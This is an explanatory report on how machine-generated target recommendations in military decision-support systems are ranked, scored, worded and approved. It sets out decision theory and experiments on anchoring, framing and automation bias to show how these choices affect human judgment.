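# How the Ranking and Framing of Machine-Generated Target Recommendations Affect Human Choice

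## What a targeting system shows the person who decides

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, ranking the choices and matching each one with a weapon or some other response. Staffs did this with lists long before they had software. A *target nomination* is a person, object or place that someone puts forward for possible attack. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, describes the lists it passes through. A candidate list holds entities that nobody has validated yet. Validated ones move to a joint target list, and those the commander approves go on a joint prioritized target list, which amounts to a formal order to engage them. U.S. practice is similar. Under the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), subordinate commands nominate targets and the joint force commander sets the priorities.

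Software now nominates some targets and helps sort them. A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and proposes or ranks options while a human takes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when developers relied heavily on intricate decision trees; today they more often train the software on large amounts of data. The Pentagon's flagship is Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. U.S. forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. An officer using such a system sees much of the battlefield as boxes, labels, numbers and rows. Someone chose how to arrange these, and their choice may affect what the officer approves.

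### From sensor to button

Suppose a drone films a truck under a line of trees, and the truck might carry a rocket launcher. Vendors and analysts have described the functions that would bring such a truck to a commander's screen.

A targeting system first detects potential targets. In Maven, computer-vision models (software that picks objects out of images) find them in live drone or satellite video, and a yellow box appears around each one on the user's screen. Designers have to choose a threshold, which is how strong a detection must be before a box appears. A low threshold fills the screen with boxes, many of them around farm vehicles. If the threshold is high, weak detections never appear, so the officer cannot judge whether they are targets.

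Next the software classifies the truck and labels it, say, "rocket launcher" or "military vehicle". Human analysts check these labels, a step that CSIS calls quick and straightforward. The designer chooses which labels are available and how they are worded. If none of them means "unclear", every doubtful truck gets a more definite label. NATO warns in its doctrine that calling something a "target" does not mean that forces may lawfully attack it, and it asks for "positive identification", a reasonable certainty that the entity is a valid military objective. The person who decides could mistake a label for that certainty.

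The next item is a score, which for the truck is 0.88. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches a display of this kind, a ranked target list that gives each entry's confidence level, sources and estimated collateral damage (the expected harm to nearby civilians and buildings). The designer decides what the number stands for and whether it appears as 0.88, as "high" or as a green bar. The designer also decides, less visibly, whether to merge confidence about a target's identity with its military value. In a merged score, a doubtfully identified command post can outrank a confidently identified truck, and the officer cannot tell from the number whether confidence or value put it there.

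The score helps determine the truck's place in a queue. Palantir's product brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) describes a board like those in project-management software, on which targets move across columns from identification to execution. Users can sort and group the targets, add warnings about ageing intelligence and link the no-strike list of protected places. An imagery analyst sees only the columns for their own stage. The software firm Systematic sells a similar board with columns for targets that are initiated, pending approval, accepted or completed. The design choices are the default order and the filter that determines which rows fit on the first screen. Doctrine has the commander set priorities, but the default order ranks the targets provisionally before the commander has looked at them.

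Maven has an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike. CSIS mentions time to strike, distance and fuel as criteria. A designer could also rank by expected harm to civilians, which might put a different aircraft at the top. The option to keep watching may not appear, because the list ranks ways to strike. With large language models, the technology behind chatbots, a designer also controls the wording. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst queries an assistant in ordinary language and gets back proposed courses of action. A written proposal can open with the chance of hitting the truck or with the size of the blast.

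Several people handle the nomination. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a process that starts when a commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, a "weaponeer" matches them with munitions, a lawyer advises on consequences, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders. Maven shortens some of these stages. Each later person may receive the label and number attached to the truck, so the display can shape more than one judgement.

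The last thing the system shows is the control for approving or rejecting a target. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*) that once a human approves a target, the software can connect the rest of the chain from sensor to weapon. In one example, a pilot had only to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The designer or the military customer decides how many approvals a strike needs, what happens if nobody responds, and how much effort each answer takes. Approving a target is easier than rejecting it if approval takes one tap and rejection requires a typed reason.

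### Decision support and autonomous weapons

If software can do all of this up to a single press, only a thin line separates advice from an autonomous weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use variations of the first definition. With a decision-support system, the software proposes the truck, a person selects it, and a separate weapon strikes it.

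The directive requires that weapon interfaces be readily understandable to trained operators and give clear feedback on the system's status, but it exempts systems that are not weapons. Software that draws an operator's attention to possible targets is therefore covered when it is part of a weapon but not when it runs as a separate program at headquarters. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a critical gap because such programs structure the decision before the human enters it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends a wider definition that would cover any software able to select and engage targets without further human intervention. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

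The human's decision carries the legal weight because the law and the chain of command apply to people. NATO doctrine gives a commander the authority to approve an engagement and requires a legal assessment beforehand, covering military necessity, the distinction between military and civilian objects, proportionality and precautions. A Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". A draft that a Senate committee finished in June 2026 would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, and that systems keep records of target-selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

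How much the human must contribute is less clear. Directive 3000.09 does not require humans to select all targets, although Defense One reports that Pentagon policy does. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, with some exceptions, requires senior review of autonomous weapons instead of banning them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) notes that the phrase has no agreed definition and that American diplomats in 2016 called it deliberately vague because the right level varies with circumstances.

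A human decision to kill carries moral weight because a person can weigh the reasons for it, answer for them afterwards and deserve blame, and a ranking algorithm cannot. This argument assumes *authorship*, meaning that the decision is attributable to the person who made it and was made for that person's own reasons. It is disputed whether a person still has authorship when a system has heavily arranged what they see on the screen. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that such systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement, and reject the assumption that they merely augment human decisions.

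### Forty nominations and time for twelve

In an invented but plausible case, the truck is one of 40 nominations that a headquarters receives during one shift, with scores from 0.60 to 0.95. The officer on duty has time to examine 12 of them properly, which means watching the video, checking the map and reading the sources. In American exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

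If the scores are evenly spaced and *calibrated*, so that eight in ten nominations scored 0.80 really are what the label claims, the average score of 0.775 means that about 31 of the 40 labels are right and 9 are wrong. If the list runs from the highest score down, the officer examines 12 nominations scored from 0.95 to about 0.85, including the truck in ninth place, and should expect about one error among them. The other eight or so errors are in the 28 rows that nobody opens. If the list runs from the lowest score up, the 12 nominations the officer examines should include about four errors.

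The better order depends on the officer's job. The first suits an officer who wants 12 sound targets quickly, and the second suits one whose job is to catch mistakes. A designer who picks the default in effect picks one of those jobs for the officer, who may not notice that there was a choice.

### Terms for what the screen can do

A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused by how the options are presented, when the information about them stays the same. For example, an officer might approve the truck as a target when the screen reads "88 percent likely to be a launcher" but refuse it when the screen reads "12 percent likely to be something else". Wood and colleagues treat framing as a fundamental difficulty for decision support because it may undermine careful judgement.

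*Choice architecture* is the wider term for how options, order, defaults and labels are arranged when a person chooses. A screen that opens on the 12 highest scores, with "approve" already ticked, is one architecture for the 40 nominations. Every list has one, because some row has to be first. The *option set* is the part of the architecture made up of the alternatives a person sees or may choose from. If the officer can pick among three weapons for the truck but has no button for further surveillance, waiting is outside the set.

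An *anchor* is a first number or suggestion that pulls later judgements towards it. An officer who reads 0.88 before watching the video might put the odds of a launcher at 85 percent, while a colleague who watches the video first would say 70. *Position bias* is the extra attention or choice an item gets from its place in a list, whatever its merit. In a queue sorted by detection time, the officer opens the entry for a truck in row 3 and never reaches one with identical evidence in row 30.

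Under *approval by consent*, the strike on the truck waits until the officer approves it. Under *approval by exception*, the strike goes ahead unless a human vetoes it in time, for example within 90 seconds. If the officer examines only 12 of 40 nominations, the other 28 do not go forward under consent unless the officer approves some of them unread. Under exception, all 28 go forward, including about eight with wrong labels if the officer worked down the list from the top.

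*Automation bias* has two forms. One is following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have known, as when an officer approves the "launcher" although the video plainly shows a milk tanker. The other is missing a problem because the machine raised no alert, as when an officer overlooks a real launcher that stands outside every yellow box. *Algorithm aversion*, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's advice although it is at least as good as the alternative. An officer shows it by discarding the whole list on Tuesday, after seeing one bad nomination on Monday, in favour of analysts who make more mistakes. A high approval rate does not establish automation bias by itself, because approving most of a mostly correct list is sensible.

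One alternative design is a *critiquing system*, which comments on the human's proposal instead of making its own. The officer first nominates the truck, and the system then warns that a clinic stands 60 metres away.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can be used to work out what an officer with limited time ought to do with a score, which gives a standard for judging whether a response to the display is a mistake. Controlled experiments come closest to proving cause, because researchers change only the order or the wording and randomly assign people to versions, but the participants are usually civilians and nobody dies if they are wrong. Simulator experiments put trained operators in front of realistic screens, often in small numbers. Experiments with AI advice on strikes are closer to the real decision, though the victims are imaginary. Records of judges or doctors who decide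 thousands of cases show real choices with real consequences, but without random assignment it is hard to separate the effect of the display from other differences between cases. Reports on fielded targeting systems describe the systems in question, but they often rely on vendors, officials or anonymous soldiers and rarely include a comparison group. Philosophical argument is needed to say when a choice under such influence still belongs to the chooser. Most of the measurements come from medicine, web search, the courts and civil aviation rather than the military, and applying each of them to a targeting queue needs justification.

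## When following a recommendation is rational and when it is a framing effect

An officer who becomes more willing to approve a target after seeing a high score has not necessarily made a mistake, because the score is evidence. To call the change an error, a researcher must first work out how much the officer's judgment should have changed. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) takes its standard from statistical decision theory. The benchmark is an agent who reads the display perfectly, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives) and picks the action with the best expected result. Even this agent's decisions can turn out badly, so an officer who approves a civilian milk tanker may still have reasoned correctly from the information on the screen.

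### How far a flag should move the officer

Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of military vehicles and 10 percent of civilian ones. The probability that a flagged vehicle is military then depends on the *base rate*, the share of military vehicles among all the vehicles in the area.

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Chance that a flagged vehicle is military |
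|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. The false alarms multiply because there are more civilian vehicles to be wrong about. Bayes' rule gets the same answers in one line:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a military vehicle than a civilian one, here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. At a base rate of 20 percent, a flag raises the odds that a vehicle is military from 1:4 to 9:4, which is a probability of 69 percent.

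The officer still has to turn this belief into a decision. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for radiologists, who should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If an officer considers a wrongful strike four times as bad as a missed launcher, the odds must exceed 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 percent. With this threshold, the same flag from the same classifier justifies approval where half the vehicles are military but not where a fifth are.

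Low base rates are most likely when software screens whole populations. Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to a disputed press report, gave almost every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. Wolf reads the rating as the probability that the person was a militant. If that is right, the rating already accounts for the base rate, and an operator who adjusted for it again would be making a mistake. But Wolf also suggests that a rating of 100 may have meant that a person showed every feature the software looked for. In that case the rating would measure only resemblance to a militant, and an operator would still need to allow for how rare militants are. Operators need the rate of false positives to work out how much weight to give a rating, and establishing it is Wolf's first recommended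 precaution at this stage.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation changes if the officer has already looked at the vehicle. In the area where 200 of 1,000 vehicles are military, suppose for simplicity that every military vehicle is a launcher. On video, 160 of them look like launchers to the officer, and so do 160 of the 800 civilian vehicles, so a vehicle that looks like a launcher is one half the time. Suppose the classifier then flags a vehicle that the officer thinks looks like a launcher.

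If the classifier used information the officer has not seen, such as radio signals, it will flag about 144 of the 160 military vehicles and 16 of the 160 civilian ones, and the officer should move from 50 to 90 percent. But if it analysed the same video, the tarpaulins and pipes that misled the officer may also cause the software to make errors. Of its 80 false alarms, 72 might then fall on the civilian vehicles that already looked suspicious to the officer. In that case, 144 of the 216 flagged vehicles that looked suspicious are launchers, and the officer should move only to 67 percent. An officer who treats the flag as independent evidence will believe 90 percent and, with a threshold of 80 percent, will approve a strike that the evidence does not support.

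Agarwal and colleagues found this error in professionals. They had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, sometimes with predictions from an algorithm that used only the X-ray. The algorithm was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. To find out why, the team fitted a version of Bayes' rule in logarithms, with two weights added:

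log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

For an ideal agent, both weights are 1 and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the agent has already seen. The best-fitting version had *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, with the ratio calculated as if the AI and the radiologist had looked at different things. So the radiologists double-counted the X-ray and, separately, gave the AI too little weight.

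These errors can offset each other. The fitted formula gives 64 percent for the truck above, close to the correct 67. The errors do not offset each other when the AI is unsure. If the officer puts the truck at 50 percent after watching the video and the software then returns a score of 0.40, that score may be low for a truck that looks this much like a launcher. It would then be a reason to lower the estimate, even though 0.40 is well above the 20 percent base rate and, taken alone, looks like a reason to raise it. In the experiment, predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when they fell in the middle of the scale. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists, since no definitive test exists for most of these conditions. The size of the effect may not carry over to targeting, but the cause is present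 wherever an analyst and a classifier look at the same footage.

Wolf distinguishes operators who re-check the data the system used from those who bring in additional features. Looking at the same video again can catch a malfunction, but it is much less likely to catch a vehicle that fools both the software and the eye. Detecting that kind of deception takes a source the classifier didn't have. An officer can take this difference into account only if the screen shows where the score came from.

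### What remains when the information is the same

Part of an officer's response to a score may come from its wording alone. Suppose 50 percent of officers approve the truck as a target when they see no score, 70 percent when the screen shows "88 percent likely to be a launcher" and 60 percent when it shows "12 percent likely to be something else". The two wordings carry the same information, so only the ten-point gap between them could be a framing effect. The rest of the increase over 50 percent is a response to evidence, though that response may be too large or too small.

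Decision researchers have usually treated any such gap as irrational, because it breaks *description invariance*, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. In the best-known test, people choose between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports a recent version in which 71 percent chose the certain programme when they read about people saved, and 55 percent when they read about people dying.

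### The objection that frames leak information

Giving people the same information in different words is harder than it looks. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that people who choose differently between logically equivalent descriptions are not necessarily irrational. To show irrationality, the descriptions must also be *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can learn nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used.

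People's choice between equivalent descriptions tends to reflect what they know. In one experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until the two were level. When asked for "a half-empty cup", they tended to hand over the one that had started full. In another, participants were more likely to describe a research team by its successes if they knew it was a strong team. A manager who gives more money to a team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50 may therefore be correctly inferring the speaker's opinion.

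Leong, McKenzie and co-authors tested in 2017 whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. One group rated a basketball player more highly after reading that he made 40 percent of his shots than after reading that he missed 60 percent. Another group guessed how well a typical player shoots, and guessed lower if they had read the "made" version. The researchers gave a third group the player's full record in neutral terms, together with one of these guesses. This group showed a similar effect without reading either framing. The effect was much smaller among people who knew basketball well and had less need to guess. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the traditional rival explanation, which is that a word like "lean" on a packet of beef has pleasant associations. The basketball result does not rule that out, but it shows that inference alone can produce a framing effect.

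The argument extends to defaults. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher point out in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* that someone usually sets the default, and that this choice tends to convey useful information. An officer who finds "approve" already ticked may reasonably conclude that the command expects approval.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues also doubt that every decision has a single right answer that a frame could lead people away from. An officer might weigh civilian harm two to three times as heavily as military gain, with no exact figure in mind. Some strikes will be better than waiting if civilian harm counts double, but worse if it counts triple. Neither choice is irrational in these cases, even if the wording determines which one the officer makes.

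The leakage account does not fully explain the disease problem, as its proponents admit. Both programmes are described in the same frame, either lives saved or lives lost, and nobody has shown how that could suggest that one programme is better.

### What an officer may infer from rank 1

A frame leaks information only if someone chose it for the case at hand. A doctor who says "85 percent survive" has picked those words for this treatment. Targeting software more often applies one template to every row, so if all 40 nominations read "likely to be a launcher", the wording gives no information about this particular truck. An officer who reads it as the designer's opinion of the truck is mistaken, even though inferring opinions from wording works well in conversation.

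Rank, by contrast, can be evidence about a particular nomination because the software assigns it case by case. The 40 nominations had scores spread evenly from 0.60 to 0.95. Suppose the screen hides the scores and the officer does not know the sorting rule. If the list is sorted by confidence, the label in the top row has a 95 percent chance of being right. If it is sorted by time of detection, the chance is the average, about 78 percent. An officer who thinks the two rules equally likely should estimate 86 percent. A list sorted by military value puts the most valuable target first, however well it has been identified. A list sorted by how soon targets will move may start with the nomination that analysts have had the least time to check.

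The objection holds, but it justifies relying on rank 1 only as far as the likely sorting rules support. Once the screen shows a calibrated score, rank adds no information about whether the identification is correct. A truck scored at 0.88 is equally likely to be a launcher in row 1 and in row 30. The officer may still have good reason to open row 1 first if the order follows the commander's priorities. But if the screen states the sorting rule and shows the score, and officers are still more ready to believe that the truck in row 1 is a launcher, the extra belief comes from presentation.

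### Designs that separate information from presentation

Researchers can test whether a ranking or recommendation affects choices even when it carries no information. They can shuffle a list so that rank is unrelated to merit, or generate recommendations at random so that following them cannot improve accuracy. Participants may not know that the order or advice is random, and if they reasonably suppose that it came from a competent system, following it is sensible given what they know. An effect in these experiments therefore shows that the ranking or recommendation changes choices, but it shows irrationality only if participants know that it is random. Even without irrationality, the effect may be enough to worry someone responsible for a targeting system, because it means a bad nomination can gain approvals from its position.

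Another method is to give every group the same complete information. When the psychologist Anton Kühberger did this with the disease problem in 1995, describing the certain option as 200 people saved and 400 not saved, the framing effect disappeared. The equivalent test on a targeting screen would show both "88 percent launcher" and "12 percent something else" and vary only which comes first or appears in larger type. In a targeting version of the basketball design, one group would see a ranked queue and report how reliable they think each nomination is. A second group would see the nominations unranked, with the first group's estimates attached. If both groups approved the same targets, that would suggest the ranking affected choices through the reliability people inferred from it.

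Whatever a study's design, its participants need enough information to work out the right answer. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human judgement. Only 10 of the 39 had given participants what an ideal agent would need in even one condition. To illustrate the problem, they describe an imaginary study of flight bookings in which participants see a prediction of delay, the model's "confidence" and its overall accuracy of 80 percent, but not how often flights are late. The confidence figure does not supply that rate, because it is the chance that the model is correct about flights of that kind, whether it predicts a delay or not. If participants then follow bad advice, the researchers cannot call it over-reliance, because no one could have calculated the correct response.

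Officers in the field may not know the base rate, so a study that withholds it can still predict what they will do, but it cannot show that they reason badly. When a study supplies the base rate, the meaning of the score and the consequences of each mistake, researchers can start to identify what went wrong. The participant may have started from the wrong base rate, misread the score, combined the evidence badly (for example, by double counting it), or reached a sound belief but chosen the wrong action.

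### Why agreement proves little

Military organisations can easily count how often officers accept the software's recommendations. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance more narrowly, as the probability that a person follows the AI when their own judgement was different. Reliance is therefore undefined when the two already agree.

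Two officers might each accept 36 of the 40 nominations. The first would have approved 35 of the 40 unaided, and defers to the software in one of the five disagreements. The second would have approved only 20, and defers in 16 of the 20 disagreements. Both have an agreement rate of 90 percent, but the first officer's reliance is 20 percent and the second's is 80 percent. The approval log doesn't show this difference. Measuring it requires a record of each officer's judgement without the software, made either beforehand or in a separate session. Agarwal and colleagues used separate sessions in one of their designs, where radiologists read the same case with and without AI at least two weeks apart.

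Even the reliance figure doesn't show whether an officer followed the right recommendations. Suppose the software was right in 16 of the second officer's 20 disagreements, and the evidence on the screen was good enough to show which 16. The right number of times to follow it is then 16. But the officer might have followed all four bad nominations and 12 of the good ones, and rejected the other four good ones. That makes eight errors without any over-reliance. Guo and colleagues call the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad *discrimination loss*. Urging this officer to be more sceptical would not fix the problem, because the officer has trouble identifying which four nominations to reject.

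## Experiments on first suggestions and confidence scores

Psychologists who study anchoring usually choose uninformative numbers, so that any movement towards them is a mistake. In 1989 Russo and Shoemaker reported asking people to add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, read the result as a year, and say whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after it. They then asked for the actual year, which is 451. People whose last three digits were higher tended to give later years. An officer has reason to move towards a confidence score, but the anchoring experiments help predict when the officer will move too far.

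### Why a first number pulls

In the older explanation, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), people start at the number, adjust away from it and stop too soon, because adjusting takes effort and the first plausible value seems good enough. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, defend a newer explanation, in which the number makes people think of things that fit it. Someone valuing a bus trip may picture a noisy city bus with hard seats after seeing a low figure, or a tour coach with a sound system after seeing a high one.

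Some findings favour the newer account of anchoring. Mussweiler and Strack asked people whether Germany's average temperature was above or below a given figure. People given 5°C were then quicker to recognise words like "snow", while those given 20°C were quicker with words like "sun". Jacowitz and Kahneman found anchoring even when people only had to say whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor, which involves no adjusting.

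The two accounts lead to different predictions about an officer who reads 0.88 before watching the video of the truck. If people adjust too little from the number, more time should help and a deadline should hurt. If the number steers attention, the officer may spend any extra time finding more things that look like a launcher, and a prompt to look for what does not fit would be a better remedy. Chapman and Johnson tested such prompts with consumer-style valuations and factual estimates. Asking people how the item differed from the anchor reduced anchoring, while asking how it resembled the anchor had no effect, presumably because people were already thinking about the resemblances. Anchoring was also stronger when people had first listed the item's features, which gave them more to compare with the anchor. A thick intelligence file might therefore increase a score's influence, though that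 is an extrapolation from undergraduate experiments.

It is less clear whether an anchor for one quantity affects estimates of another. Strack and Mussweiler found that a figure for the height of the Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of its height but not of its width. That would suggest that a confidence score for a target's identity does not affect an officer's estimate of civilian harm. But Wilson and colleagues found that after people compared a number with the number of physicians in a phone book, it shifted their estimates of how many countries belong to the United Nations.

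### Professionals with other evidence in front of them

Northcraft and Neale (1987) had students and estate agents tour a house and value it, and varied the listing price they saw. Despite the tour, both groups gave higher valuations when the listing price was higher. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman reports that the difference in valuations was 41 percent of the difference between the high and low listing prices for the agents, and 48 percent for the students. The agents' behaviour is partly defensible, since a seller's price in a real market carries some information about a house.

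*Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether a dice roll could influence sentencing decisions. German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and rolled a pair of dice that the researchers had loaded to show either 3 or 9. They then said whether the sentence in months should be above or below that number, and gave an exact sentence. The average was about eight months after a 9 and five after a 3.

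Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the readers believed was from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Because every case came with a suggestion, these gaps combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

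A smaller successor, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), added readings without AI. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without it. On some scans, the software marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called 63 percent of those scans unremarkable without the mark and 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable either way. It remains unclear how much experience protects readers, because each percentage is based on only 30 readings and Dratsch's experts were misled by wrong AI suggestions.

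Not every display changes the decision. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026), residents gave higher likelihood scores when they had AI support, but the support had no significant effect on the category they assigned. An officer's estimate could likewise move towards the software's, from 50 to 60 percent, and still fall short of an 80 percent threshold for approval.

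### Time pressure and extra time

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI's suggestion influenced expert estimates. They asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. A weighted average described their final estimates, with a weight of 0.55 on their own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.48 for the half of the images they assessed under a ten-second countdown and 0.41 for the rest.

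The AI improved accuracy overall. In 38 of 560 assessments, though, a mistaken AI estimate led an expert to move from a correct unaided estimate to the wrong side of a clinically important 25 percent threshold. The AI corrected an expert's estimate across the same threshold in 29 assessments. The countdown did not make switches to the wrong side more common, but with it those estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19.

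Rosbach and colleagues call the shift anchoring, but a weight of 0.44 is not excessive in itself. They cite a benchmark of about half for advice that is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. All participants also looked at the images a second time, which would probably have moved poor estimates towards the truth, and so towards an accurate AI, even if the AI's figure had been hidden. No group repeated the task without the AI to measure this effect. Better evidence of a bias is that poor AI figures still pulled estimates towards them, though less strongly than accurate ones did.

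*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments on whether more time reduces anchoring on an AI's answer. In the first, 47 online workers learned to predict whether students would pass a class, then made predictions while seeing an AI's answer. The researchers reversed the AI's correct answer in eight cases that a trained participant could solve. Participants rejected 48 percent of these wrong answers when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. This is consistent with the theory that people adjust too little from an initial answer because they lack time.

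The second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. It used the AI's own errors, and participants had some information that the AI lacked. Where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone were right 62 percent of the time. People who saw its answer were right 36 percent of the time with 18 seconds per case, and 38 percent when given 25 seconds for these uncertain cases. Adding a label saying the AI's confidence was low, along with the extra time, raised accuracy to 44 percent, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Extra time seems to have helped mainly when people also had a reason to doubt the answer. No group saw the label without the extra time, so the label may not work alone. Overall accuracy was about 61 or 62 percent in every group, with or without the AI.

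### What the number describes

All of this assumes that the person knows what a score means. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reports the experiment closest to a targeting screen, with 60 university students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while watching for a person in photographs from simulated drones. They could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automated detector announced "Danger" or stayed silent. All three groups had the same detector, but the researchers described its reliability differently to each group.

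| What the group was told | Weaker detector | Silences accepted unchecked | Stronger detector | Silences accepted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it is right overall | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| How often an alert is right, and how often a silence is right | 54% and 92% | 84% | 78% and 97% | 91% |
| Share of threats it flags, and share of empty scenes it leaves alone | 87% and 69% | 38% | 93% and 89% | 60% |

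Manufacturers of tests and sensors often publish the figures in the bottom row, which are the hardest to use because the operator has to combine them with the base rate. Students given these figures checked the photographs far more often when the detector gave no alert, and their tracking was worse. The wording did not significantly affect trust, how often students acted on an alert without checking, or the accuracy of threat detection.

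Du and colleagues treat 92 percent as the ideal rate of accepting the weaker detector's silences, because 92 percent of them were correct. That standard is doubtful because all silences looked alike, so checking was worthwhile either for all of them or for none. A check had an 8 percent chance of finding a threat worth at most 5 points, an average gain of no more than 0.4, and it took the student away from a tracking task worth up to 10. The best policy was probably never to check. Students who knew how often a silence was right came closest to the ideal, whether it is set at 92 or 100 percent.

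In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded aircraft in a naval battle game with advice from two AI agents. Half of the players saw a "confidence score" beside each recommendation. The score was the log probability that the agent's software gave to its chosen action, which measures how strongly the software favours the action, not how likely the action is to succeed. The game included some badly trained agents, which can strongly favour bad moves.

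### A percentage, a band or no score

Displaying an AI's confidence changes people's behaviour. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were slightly surer of their own decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high, whichever kind of explanation they received. In breast cancer care, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that low displayed confidence reduced trust and agreement and lengthened diagnosis, while high confidence raised trust only a little. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interface designs and found that displaying confidence levels helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. The title of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) indicates that confidence does not always persuade. A target nomination is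 also a kind of accusation, so officers might sometimes wrongly reject confident nominations.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see either a percentage or a band for the same advice. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends numbers where people expect statistics, and suggests word categories or a simple ordering of results elsewhere.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on what a label adds to a number. The researchers had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. The software gave a percentage for every finding and added a red triangle at 60 percent or above. Eleven radiologists saw the percentages and triangles from the start. They reported 20 percent of the findings that the software scored just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it. The other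 eight gave their own answers before seeing the software's and seldom changed them, so their rates, 25 and 40 percent, mostly reflect the X-rays. After fitting a line to all the scores, the researchers estimated the jump at the threshold as 24 points for the radiologists who saw the software's output from the start and 11 for the others. The triangle seems to have added about 13 points, even though the radiologists could also see the percentage and a score of 60 is barely stronger evidence than 59.

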